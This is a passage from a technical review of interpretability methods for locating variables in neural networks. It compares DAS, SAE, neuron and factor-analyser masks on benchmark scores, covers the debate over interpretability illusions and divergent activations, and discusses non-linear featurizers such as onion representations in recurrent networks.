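Mueller and colleagues test for that and allow larger subspaces. They compare DAS and full-vector patching with masks over neurons, principal components and SAE features. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) reprints many of the scores layer by layer, which shows where each method succeeds.

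The table gives the results for the position of the correct answer in Gemma 2 2B. A swap with no effect would average 33% on these pairs. The PCA row comes from the reprinted scores, which differ from the benchmark's summary by up to two points for other methods.

| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 93% |
| Mask over neurons | 63% | 84% |
| Mask over principal components | 54% | 78% |
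| Mask over SAE features | 51% | 65% |
| Full vector | 44% | 77% |

In the first table of this section, selecting neurons adds 7 points to full-vector patching at the best layer, and learning new directions adds another 9. On the mean, selection adds 19 points and learned directions add 14. Principal components do no better than the full vector at the best layer, so the directions of large variation don't isolate the position here. At most 35 test questions remain after filtering, so gaps of a few points at the best layer are unreliable.

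All three masks score best at layer 17. At layer 16, the mask over principal components scores only 37%, close to no effect. The same dip occurs at layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, where PCA and SAE masks fall to 33% and 34%. We would expect this if the position were moving between the two tested tokens, with neither copy sufficient by itself at that layer. The methods differ greatly in how well they isolate the variable, so their agreement is good evidence that something changes there.

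For the answer letter, the order at the best layer is reversed. Full-vector patching scores 100%, the neuron mask 99% and DAS 97%. Patching the full vector at the last layer always transfers the letter, and a neuron mask can nearly match this by selecting almost every neuron.

### Do SAE features do worst?

Mueller and colleagues rank SAE features last in their summary. This ranking is correct for the masks on answer position, but their scores for city attributes don't support it. The table gives the best layer for each combination, as reprinted by Shafran and colleagues.

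| Variable | Model | PCA mask | SAE mask | Neuron mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 72% | 70% | 84% |
| Continent | Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 71% | 78% | 81% |
| Language | Gemma 2 2B | 56% | 59% | 58% | 70% |
| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
| Country | Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 56% | 65% | 68% |
| Country | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% | 60% | 64% |

DAS scores highest in every row. SAE features score higher than principal components in four of the six, and for continent and language in Gemma they also score slightly higher than neurons. Neurons score clearly higher than SAE features for country in Gemma and for continent and language in Llama. Overall, SAE features are usually no better than neurons and sometimes worse.

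These percentages make the methods look more effective than they are, because doing nothing scores at least 50%. Half of the base prompts ask about an attribute the swap should not change. The baseline is higher for continent than for country because two random cities often share a continent. In the last four layers of Gemma, the SAE and neuron masks both score between 50% and 51% for country, presumably because neither has a useful effect. Against a baseline of 50%, the best SAE layer gains about 6 points and the best DAS layer about 18.

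In early layers the SAE mask does worse than an empty mask, which would have scored about 50%. It scores 34% for country at Gemma's first layer and stays below 50% for the first six layers. Its mean over all layers is 49%, compared with 53% for the neuron mask. The scores below 50% therefore reflect a problem with mask training as well as with the features.

The cross-entropy loss may be responsible, because it heavily penalizes confident errors. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of almost 1 on half of the pairs and 0.001 on the other half, the average loss is about 3.5. A swap that changes the probability to 0.3 on every pair lowers the loss to 1.2, but it can produce fewer correct answers because some other word may now be the most likely one. Using validation data to choose between the trained mask and an empty one would avoid this problem.

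Steering tests independently support the unfavourable result for SAEs. In *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark of how well interventions steer a model's writing towards a named concept, Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines beat SAEs. In a later version of that test, Shafran and colleagues found that prompting and a direction trained with supervision outperformed every unsupervised method, including SAEs. Steering tests don't use a causal model or counterfactual answers, so the unfavourable result isn't just a consequence of how Mueller and colleagues designed their pairs.

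But both benchmarks start from concepts already named, which favours supervised methods and can't show whether SAEs reveal unexpected variables. Mueller and colleagues also used public SAEs, without an exhaustive search over hyperparameters. A public SAE has to cover all kinds of text, while the benchmark tests a handful of distinctions within a narrow set of prompts. The results are a good reason not to choose a public SAE to locate a known variable, but they are weaker evidence about what a larger SAE, or one trained on more relevant text, could do.

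### Regions in place of directions

Shafran and colleagues propose a different list of features, based on the idea that activations cluster. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the activation space into regions and gives each region its own few directions. An activation in region j has the form

h = μ_j + W_j·z + ε

where μ_j is the region's centre, W_j has R columns, z gives the position along those columns, and ε is noise. Training adjusts the centres, the directions and the noise to make a set of observed activations as probable as possible. It needs no labels and no causal model. To describe a new activation, the method finds the region most likely to have produced it and computes z within that region.

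In mixtures trained on 100 million activations from ordinary text, some regions cover a broad theme and others a single word. One region in Llama contains film genres, and its directions separate fantasy from detective stories and television comedies. Another contains the word "National", and its directions distinguish sports leagues from government committees. As with DAS, only a region's subspace as a whole has a definite meaning, not its individual columns.

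For MIB, the researchers trained a mask over two kinds of feature, the region an activation belongs to and its coordinates within that region. Copying the region moves the base activation from its own region's centre to that of the counterfactual's region. This resembles a mean difference, except that the groups come from clustering rather than labels.

The table gives the mixture's score at its best layer and its lead, in points, over three other methods. A negative lead means the other method did better.

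| Variable and model | Mixture | Lead over SAE mask | Lead over neuron mask | Lead over DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 85.7% | 14.0 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| Language, Gemma | 64.0% | 5.1 | 6.0 | −5.7 |
| Country, Gemma | 60.0% | 3.9 | −5.0 | −7.7 |
| Answer position, Gemma | 80.2% | 15.3 | −1.9 | −11.8 |
| Continent, Llama | 81.6% | 11.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Language, Llama | 67.3% | 10.5 | 4.2 | −1.8 |
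| Country, Llama | 62.8% | 5.2 | 2.4 | −1.3 |
| Answer position, Llama | 70.5% | 4.9 | −4.5 | −21.2 |

Shafran and colleagues claim that the mixture outperforms unsupervised methods and competes with supervised ones. It beats SAEs in every case and neuron masks in five of eight, but it loses to plain principal components, which score 74.3%, on answer position in Llama. It comes close to DAS on city attributes in Llama.

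The word "unsupervised" can be misleading here, because the same kind of supervised mask selects the features for the mixture, the SAEs and the neurons. The comparison with neuron masks is therefore between two lists of features with similar supervision, both selected using the causal model.

The comparison with SAEs has a larger problem. For these scores, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures on the benchmark's own training prompts instead of using the large ones trained on ordinary text, while the SAEs were general-purpose. They trained the mixtures separately for each layer, with 25 or 50 regions for city attributes and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. Some or all of the mixtures' lead could come from training on the benchmark's prompts, and an SAE trained on those same prompts would be the natural control.

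They also tried two region counts and two values of R for each task, and reported the best combination's score on the validation split. The scores for the other methods came from Mueller and colleagues, who hadn't tuned them this way. Picking the best of four settings could easily produce the leads of 1.5 and 0.5 points over DAS, but the leads of 10 points or more over SAEs are much too large to explain this way.

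Shafran and colleagues included a good control for the mixture. They replaced it with a single factor analyser of the same rank, which has one centre and so no regions to choose between. This scored as well as the full mixture on city attributes, but on answer position it reached only 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama, barely above the 33% that a swap with no effect would score.

A second test in Gemma removed the other half of the features, leaving only the centres available to the mask. The scores for continent, language and country barely changed, at 86%, 64% and 59%, but the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Shafran and colleagues infer that the city attributes depend mainly on an activation's region, but the single analyser did equally well on those attributes without any regions. Either kind of feature is therefore enough for the city attributes in this test, so the results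 don't show which kind describes how the network stores a city's continent. Answer position seems to require both kinds.

The number of regions may explain why continent does best and country worst. Fifty regions are enough for each continent to have its own, but there are far more countries than regions. Varying the number of regions and recording which cities fall into each one would test this.

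The neuron mask's layer profile for country in Gemma points to the middle of the network, while the mixture's points to the end. From layer 6 to layer 14, the neuron mask scores between 52% and 57%, and the mixture scores between 41% and 50%, no better than doing nothing. In the last eight layers, the neuron mask falls back to about 50% and the mixture settles near 60%. The late swaps may transfer a finished answer instead of a fact about the city. Separate scores for the benchmark's Wikipedia counterfactuals could test this, but the reprinted scores combine them with the questions.

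For answer position in Gemma, the mixture's mean over all layers is 51%, the same as for SAEs and lower than for principal components. Its advantage over SAEs at the best layer comes from the last nine layers, where it always scores higher. It scores lower than SAEs in 15 of the first 17 layers. The mixture is a reasonable choice over an SAE for a single intervention at layer 17, but both are much worse than DAS for tracing the variable through the earlier layers.

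## When a swap works through pathways the model does not normally use

A swap can score well on new pairs and beat the baselines in the previous section, yet still produce the right output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They argued that DAS can find a direction that changes the output as predicted even at a site that plays no part in the task.

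### Combining a disconnected and a dormant direction

The argument has four steps:

1. A swap along a unit direction v moves the activation by (v·Δ)v, where Δ is again h(c) − h(b). This changes the output only if the two inputs differ along v and later layers respond to movement along v.
2. Two different parts of v can meet these two conditions. One part, p, is *disconnected*: it varies with the concept, but later layers ignore it. The other part, s, is *dormant*: later layers would respond to it, but it has the same value on every normal input.
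3. A swap along p alone has no effect on the output, and a swap along s alone moves nothing. A swap along a mixture reads the difference between the inputs from p and writes some of it into s, which changes the output.
4. DAS training rewards any direction that gives the right output, so it may settle on such a mixture. The swap's success is then no evidence that the network normally carries the variable along v.

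If p and s are unit vectors at right angles and v = cos α·p + sin α·s, the swap moves the activation along s by

sin α · cos α · (p·Δ)

The movement along s is largest when v contains equal parts of p and s, at 45 degrees, where it equals half the natural difference along p.

For example, a network with three hidden units could have an input x of +1 or −1, an activation h = (x, x, 0), and an output h1 + 2·h3. The first unit carries x to the output. The second also holds x but is disconnected, because it does not affect the output. The third has a weight of 2 in the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for both inputs.

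If the base is x = 1 and the counterfactual is x = −1, their coordinates along the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Replacing the base's coordinate with the counterfactual's adds (0, −1, −1) to the base activation.

| What is swapped | Resulting vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| h1 | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| h2 | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| h2 and h3 together | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
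| The direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Swapping the mixture of h2 and h3 flips the output from 1 to −1, although h2 has no effect on the output and h3 never varies across inputs. The swap also flips −1 to 1, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, the same as for h1, and testing more pairs would not distinguish the mixture from h1.

Swapping h2 and h3 together leaves the output at 1, even though the plane they span contains the direction that flips it. The matrix M from Tanyel and Ayvaz's 2026 paper, introduced in the section on choosing k, shows that this pattern is general. If the difference between two activations is perpendicular to the gradient of the log odds, M has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal magnitude. Swapping the whole vector then has no first-order effect, while swapping the direction halfway between the difference and the gradient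 has the largest possible effect.

In a transformer, such mixtures are especially likely inside a feed-forward block. In GPT-2 small, the block expands a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden activations, and an output matrix maps these back to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the block's output.

When an attention head writes a variable into the residual stream and a head several layers later reads it, every feed-forward block between them receives the variable as part of its input. Each block's hidden activations therefore vary with the variable, including in the dimensions the output matrix ignores. Some other hidden direction will write whatever the later head reads, because the output matrix can produce any vector of 768 numbers. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect some mixture of these two kinds of direction to work in every such block, whether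 or not the block contributes to the task.

### A feed-forward block in GPT-2 small

They tested this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the same model passes along one variable, the position of the repeated name. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write it into the residual stream at the last token, and name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to select which name to copy. The feed-forward block in layer 8 is between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

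Makelov and colleagues trained one-dimensional DAS inside this block and in the residual stream just after it, then tested both directions on new names, objects, places and a new sentence template. They measured the model's preference for the correct name as the log odds of that name over the other one, and calculated the percentage of this preference that each swap removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average. They also counted how often the model then predicted the other name.

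The researchers then split each direction into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that does not, and swapped each part separately. For the block, they used its output matrix as the later weights. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so there they used the weights with which three name movers read from the stream.

| Site | What is swapped | Preference removed | Other name predicted |
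|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | All hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block | DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward block | Part that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward block | Part that later weights ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Part that name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
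| Residual stream | Part that name movers ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Inside the block, swapping along the DAS direction removes almost half of the preference, while swapping all 3,072 activations slightly strengthens it. The direction has one part that later weights read and one that they ignore. Most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. The two parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture that the argument predicts. The ignored part also separates sentences by name order much better than the other part does.

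The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when the researchers remove the ignored part. About 91% of its length lies in the dimensions that the name movers read, compared with about half for a random direction. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction, but the test requires an earlier analysis, like that of Wang and colleagues, to identify which heads matter.

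Larger subspaces have the same problem. With a 100-dimensional subspace, the swap inside the block removed 62% of the preference and produced the other name 13% of the time.

In another test, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on a feed-forward block with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real block's. They measured how each swap changed the random block's output and added that change to the real block's output. DAS found a direction that removed even more of the preference than the one it found in the trained block. The random block had learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in the trained block is very weak evidence about what that block has learned.

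The researchers found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping one direction inside a feed-forward block could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction or swapped the whole hidden vector. They also showed that these swaps are closely related to rank-one editing, which changes a fact by adding a simple correction to a block's output matrix. This could explain why earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

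They advise running DAS in the residual stream because, at a given token, every earlier contribution passes through it, whereas information can bypass a feed-forward block. They also advise supporting any result with further tests of how the network uses the direction.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information across neurons. A network's inputs produce activations in only part of the activation space, and there is no reason why that part should exclude the dimensions that later weights map to zero. A direction that truly carries a variable can therefore have a large component in those dimensions.

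Their counterexample uses the three-unit network with its units in a different order. In the order used here, the output weights are (1, 0, 2), so the output depends only on the component along (1, 0, 2)/√5. Removing the part of the h1 direction that does not affect the output leaves (0.2, 0, 0.4), and a swap along this vector has only 20% of the original effect. By the proposed test, h1 would therefore look like an illusion, even though everyone agrees that it carries x.

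The 20% figure depends on leaving the shortened vector as it is. A swap uses its direction twice, once to read and once to write, so a vector of length 0.45 has only a fifth of the effect of a unit vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1. Wu and colleagues mention this in a footnote and expect it to make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss completely:

| Original direction | Effect kept without rescaling | Effect kept with rescaling |
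|---|---|---|
| h1 | 20% | 100% |
| (0, 1, 1)/√2 | 40% | 100% |

Rescaling doesn't fix the test in this example, because the mixture also passes. The output is a single number, so its weights read only one direction, and removing everything else makes both directions identical. The output matrix of GPT-2 small's feed-forward block reads 768 dimensions, so the test can be informative there. A researcher therefore has to check how many dimensions the later weights read before relying on the test.

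Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the sentences right, so they interpret an IIA of 4.2% inside the block as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the preference measure can show a large effect even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference.

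That criticism applies less well to these sentences, where the model favours the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7% of that preference lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this shift matters because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three shifts of this size would change it. Still, anyone who insisted on a high IIA would not have found the variable in this block.

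The objection to the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the counterfactual's answer, and we wouldn't expect it to work on other facts. The experiments show that a swap in a block can make the model produce a different fact even when the block doesn't store that fact. They don't show that DAS would be equally misleading if it were trained on many pairs and tested on different ones.

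The two groups agree on where GPT-2 small holds the name's position. In their own runs, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% inside the feed-forward block. The IIA was about 11% in the residual stream before layer 8 and 48% at the output of that layer's attention, which suggests that the position information comes mainly from attention. No single attention head gave an IIA above 0%, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20%, so the variable seems to be spread over many heads.

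### Whether a localisation must use natural variation

The disagreement is about what a successful swap shows. In the three-unit network, we can replace h2 and h3 by the coordinates

a = (h2 + h3)/√2 and b = (h3 − h2)/√2

The output is then h1 + √2·a + √2·b, and on input x these three terms equal x, x and −x. By this description, the network holds x three times, and two of the copies cancel. The output flips because swapping a changes one of the copies that normally cancel.

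Wu and colleagues consider this an equally valid description of the network. Causal abstraction has no preferred coordinates, and two different accounts can both predict every swap in a given set. If the mixture occurred in a real model, Wu and colleagues would consider it interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice is arbitrary in the three-unit network. In a real transformer, they prefer the description in which the block does not contribute, for three reasons. First, DAS finds a similar direction when the block's weights are random. Second, strong features that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common. Third, every block between two communicating heads may contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all of those blocks contributed to the task, since most tasks seem to involve few components.

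The main question is therefore whether a localisation must rely only on variation that occurs when the network runs normally. Someone who wants to control a model doesn't need that restriction, because a swap that reliably changes the output is useful whatever route it takes. But saying that a network *uses* a variable at a site is a claim about its normal processing. A route that carries no signal on any normal input can't explain how the network solves the task, so Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about localisation. However, their null-space test identifies such routes less reliably than the argument might suggest.

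### Most partial swaps create unnatural activations

We can't reject every swap that produces an activation no input produces, because this would also rule out the correct swap in the three-unit network. The only natural activations there are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). Exchanging h1 copies the −1 from the second into the first and gives (−1, 1, 0), a combination that no input produces.

Grant and colleagues call such activations divergent and prove that they are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. One activation lies at the right edge, (r, 0) from the centre, and another at the top, (0, r). Replacing the first activation's second coordinate with the other's gives (r, r), which is 1.41·r from the centre and outside the disc. Swaps of individual coordinates are guaranteed to stay within the natural set only if it already contains every combination of the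 coordinates' values. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition.

Causal models contain many correlated features, and swapping one of them can create a combination that never occurs normally. In the addition example, swapping in a carry of 0 combines that carry with ones digits of 7 and 5, which never happens in a correct sum. The experiment needs this combination to predict 32, so the method involves some divergence from normal activations.

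Grant and colleagues also tested three methods for divergence in language models: adding a mean difference, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that points in one cloud must travel to reproduce another. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. For the sparse autoencoder, the divergence came from rebuilding alone, without a swap. Adding the reconstruction error back, as Mueller and colleagues do, would remove that divergence, though a swap could introduce new divergence.

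### When divergence is harmful

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the researcher is making a claim about. One example is movement in dimensions that the next weight matrix maps to zero. Another is a change in the size of a variable when later layers use only its sign. The change may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention.

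Whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim. In the three-unit network, the mixture gives (1, 0, −1), while the natural activation for x = −1 is (−1, −1, 0). The output weights map the difference, (2, 1, −1), to 2 − 2 = 0, so the divergence is harmless for a claim about the final output. It is pernicious for a claim about the route, because the natural output of −1 comes from h1, while the swapped output combines 1 from h1 with −2 from h3.

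Another of their examples has a hidden pathway that an ordinary steering vector activates. A small network adds up three units, each of which outputs 0 if its input is negative, and classifies an input as A if the sum is positive. Each class has two possible activations:

| Class | Activation | Values of the three units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
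| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B activation makes the network output A, a success rate of 100%, but one of the two swaps works through a pathway the network does not normally use. For the first B activation, the whole sum comes from the third unit, which is 0 on all four natural activations. The second B activation reaches A through the first unit, as one of the natural A activations does.

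A hidden pathway may also change the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend this network with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. After steering, the first B activation still gives A when the context value is below 0.75, but gives C above that. None of the four natural activations gives C until the context value exceeds 1.25. A test set with only context values below 0.75 would miss this effect, and it isn't practical to test every context in a language model.

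### Training swaps to stay closer to natural activations

The proposed remedy is the extra loss term described in the section on DAS. This term pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. It reduced divergence in both a language model and a small synthetic network without lowering the IIA.

The synthetic network had ten classes, which combined two values of one feature with five of another, and 16 dimensions of noise. To test transfer, Grant and colleagues divided the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, trained on one and tested on the other. Subspaces that produced less divergence in training tended to score better on the other group, and this divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in those scores. The result is promising, but the researchers haven't shown that the relationship holds in a language model.

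An average of natural activations also isn't always natural. In the steering example, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes all three units 0, so the network classifies it as B. Pulling swapped activations towards this average would move them towards the wrong answer. The remedy should work best when all activations with the same values form one compact cluster. If they form several, a nearby natural activation would probably be a better target than the overall average.

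Even a slight movement can activate a hidden unit, and the researchers acknowledge that their loss doesn't distinguish pernicious from harmless divergence.

### What a researcher can measure

Full-vector patching is also a quick check for the illusion. If patching the whole vector has no effect but patching one direction inside it has a large effect, as in GPT-2 small's feed-forward block, that direction needs further evidence. A direction is less suspicious if the whole vector also has an effect, even if the direction's effect is larger. For example, patching the residual-stream direction removed 140.7% of the preference, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector, and both sides of the dispute accept that direction.

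Inside a feed-forward block, the researcher can use the output matrix to split the learned direction into a part that affects the block's output and a part that does not. The researcher measures the length of each part, then rescales both and measures the effect of swapping the first part and how much natural activations vary along it. If the part with no effect is long and natural activations barely vary along the other, the direction matches the pattern of the illusion. Retraining DAS on a copy of the block with random weights shows how much of the effect is possible without anything the block has learned.

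To measure divergence, the researcher needs natural activations that already have the values the swap should create. The distance between these and the swapped activations is informative only next to the distance between two natural samples. An average over all pairs can hide a few extreme cases, so it helps to check individual activations too. Grant and colleagues suggest a method for this:

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are closest to the swapped one.
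2. Fit a few principal components to these neighbours.
3. Project the swapped activation onto them and keep what is left over.
4. Add this remainder to natural activations and see whether the output changes.

If the output stays the same, the remainder probably doesn't affect claims about the output in the contexts tested, but it may still affect claims about an intermediate layer.

To check a claim about the pathway, the researcher can record which later units are active after the swap but inactive on natural inputs that have the values the swap was meant to set. In the steering example, this check would identify the third unit. Large language models often use smoother activation functions, so the researcher has to look for activations outside their natural range rather than changes from zero. The researcher can then repeat the swap with the unusual units held at their natural values to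 test whether they caused the change in output.

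## How flexible a featurizer may be

The swaps in that dispute were all linear, and a more flexible featurizer has even more ways to reach pathways that a network doesn't normally use. It is still worth considering because a network may store a variable in a form that no linear subspace can isolate.

Linear methods can handle some curved representations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so DAS with two directions can swap the day. Linear methods fail when two variables share the same directions.

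### Position stored as magnitude

Suppose a network stores a sequence of two tokens in a single number,

h = t₁ + 0.1·t₂

where t₁ and t₂ are +1 for the token "a" and −1 for the token "b".

| Sequence | h |
|---|---|
| a a | 1.1 |
| a b | 0.9 |
| b a | −0.9 |
| b b | −1.1 |

The sign of h gives the first token. Subtracting that token's value leaves 0.1 or −0.1, and the sign of the remainder gives the second token. If the base is "a b" and the counterfactual is "b a", swapping only the second token should give "a a", or 1.1. But h has a single coordinate, so a linear swap can only copy nothing (0.9) or everything (−0.9). The non-linear featurizer

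F(h) = ( sign(h), h − sign(h) )

separates the two tokens. It gives (1, −0.1) for the base and (−1, 0.1) for the counterfactual. Swapping the second feature gives (1, 0.1), and adding these two numbers gives 1.1.

Csordás, Potts and colleagues found a larger version of this code in trained networks (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single state vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then had to repeat them. The smallest network repeated 95% of sequences exactly, and those with at least 128 numbers in their state made almost no errors.

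The researchers first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of DAS that learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. It failed on the small networks, so they tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and then a code based on magnitude. The table gives the accuracy of each intervention.

| Size of state | Subspace per position | Subspace per token pair | Magnitude |
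|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The first column is a harder test than the other two because it often changes several positions at once, while they each change one token at a time. In the two smallest networks, only the third works.

These networks store each token along the same direction at every position, with a scale that depends on the position. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest scale, receives it back as its next input, removes it from the state and then outputs the next token. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. It needs only 30 directions for 30 tokens, whereas a separate direction for each token at each of nine positions would require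 270 in a state of 48 or 64 numbers.

The pattern is visible in the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In a network whose state has 64 numbers, all the gates close gradually together, so later tokens enter at a smaller scale. In the largest network, individual gates close sharply at different positions, which reserves part of the state for each position.

To replace token x at position j with token y, the magnitude-based intervention computes

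h′ = h + s(j)·(E(y) − E(x)), with s(j) = g·γʲ + β·j + b

E holds a learned vector for each token, and training also sets g, γ, β and b separately for each entry of h. With γ and β fixed at 1, accuracy was only 21%, so the exponential change in scale matters. For a state of 64 numbers, the intervention has 2,176 learned numbers and a 64 × 64 rotation has 2,016 free parameters, so the intervention's advantage over DAS doesn't come from having many more parameters. The intervention does have the advantage of being told which token to remove, so it tests writing but not reading. A separate probe that removes tokens in order reads the sequence with 98% accuracy.

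DAS worked on equally small GRUs trained without receiving their own outputs as inputs, so small size alone doesn't explain its failure. The onion intervention did much worse on those networks, so it can't fit every network. But it scored 94% on the largest network in the table, where every position has its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this works because that network's gates also close in sequence, so a smooth change of scale approximates their effect well enough. A high score for a non-linear featurizer is therefore weak evidence that the network needs a non-linear code.

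It is unclear how common onion representations are. They work for recalling items in a fixed order but not for accessing an arbitrary position at any time, and the study tested only GRUs. The researchers suspect that transformers could learn them too, because a language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream.

### A map that can match any algorithm

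The onion featurizer has a specific form with a few adjustable parts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens if a featurizer only has to be invertible. It proves that some invertible map will then align any causal model with any network, with an IIA of 100%, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
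3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes it the network's clear first choice.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the causal model when nobody intervenes.

Most of these conditions are easy to satisfy. The researchers prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail when a language model has a large vocabulary and its output layer can never make some tokens the most likely prediction, but the researchers cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

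The proof is easiest to follow for one variable at one layer. Suppose we want to find a carry in a network that adds two-digit numbers correctly.

The map first gives each ordinary activation a list of coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input by itself. For example, every coordinate could be 0.1725 for 17 + 25 and 0.3047 for 30 + 47. This is always possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. We then label the first coordinate as the carry. It determines the carry, but only because it determines the whole input.

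Swapping the first coordinate from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 gives the list (0.3047, 0.1725, …). No ordinary input produces this list, so the inverse map can send it to any activation not already assigned to another list. The list contains enough information to work out the causal model's prediction. The model takes the carry of 0 from 30 + 47 and everything else from 17 + 25, which gives 32. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output 32. Since networks are continuous, all activations close enough to that one do so too. There are uncountably many of these and only countably many are already assigned, so the inverse map can send the list to an unassigned one, and the network then outputs 32.

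Doing the same for every mixed list gives a perfect IIA, whether or not the network represents a carry, because the inverse map computes the sum and the later layers only have to output it. Any other causal model that adds correctly would fit equally well. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer to also cover several variables at different depths.

With a rotation, the inverse can't map each mixed list to whatever answer is convenient, because the swap formula determines what each one maps to once DAS has learned its directions.

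The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. The map in the proof could send neighbouring activations to points that are far apart, and constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. The researchers call this an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map from a limited dataset, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

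### What learned maps can do

To find out, the researchers replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits a vector into two halves, p and q, and computes

p′ = p + f(q)

q′ = q + g(p′)

where f and g are small neural networks. Subtracting g(p′) from q′ recovers q, and subtracting f(q) from p′ recovers p, so the map is invertible whatever f and g compute. Adding layers or making f and g wider makes it more flexible.

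The first test was the hierarchical equality task from the original DAS experiments. With linear maps, IIA again dropped sharply at the third layer for the causal models that store one or both equalities, but with a ten-layer RevNet it was close to perfect at every layer.

The linear profile could still be right despite this result. By the third layer the network has probably merged the equalities into its answer. The activation still differs slightly between inputs, and a flexible map can use these differences to recover the equalities, work out the new answer and write it back. The non-linear profile may therefore show where the equalities can be recovered, while the linear profile is closer to showing where the network still uses them separately.

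The third causal model, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though by the theorem a perfect map exists. When the RevNet was trained on 1.28 million examples, its IIA never rose above 55% even on those examples. With 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on the training set, so it could memorise a small set but lacked the capacity to fit the large one. No two of 1.28 million sampled inputs gave the same activation, so the activations probably still encoded the object's identity. But at the third layer, the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart for inputs with the same answer, compared with 0.09 for inputs with different answers. A low IIA can therefore reflect the limits of a non-linear map as well as those of the network.

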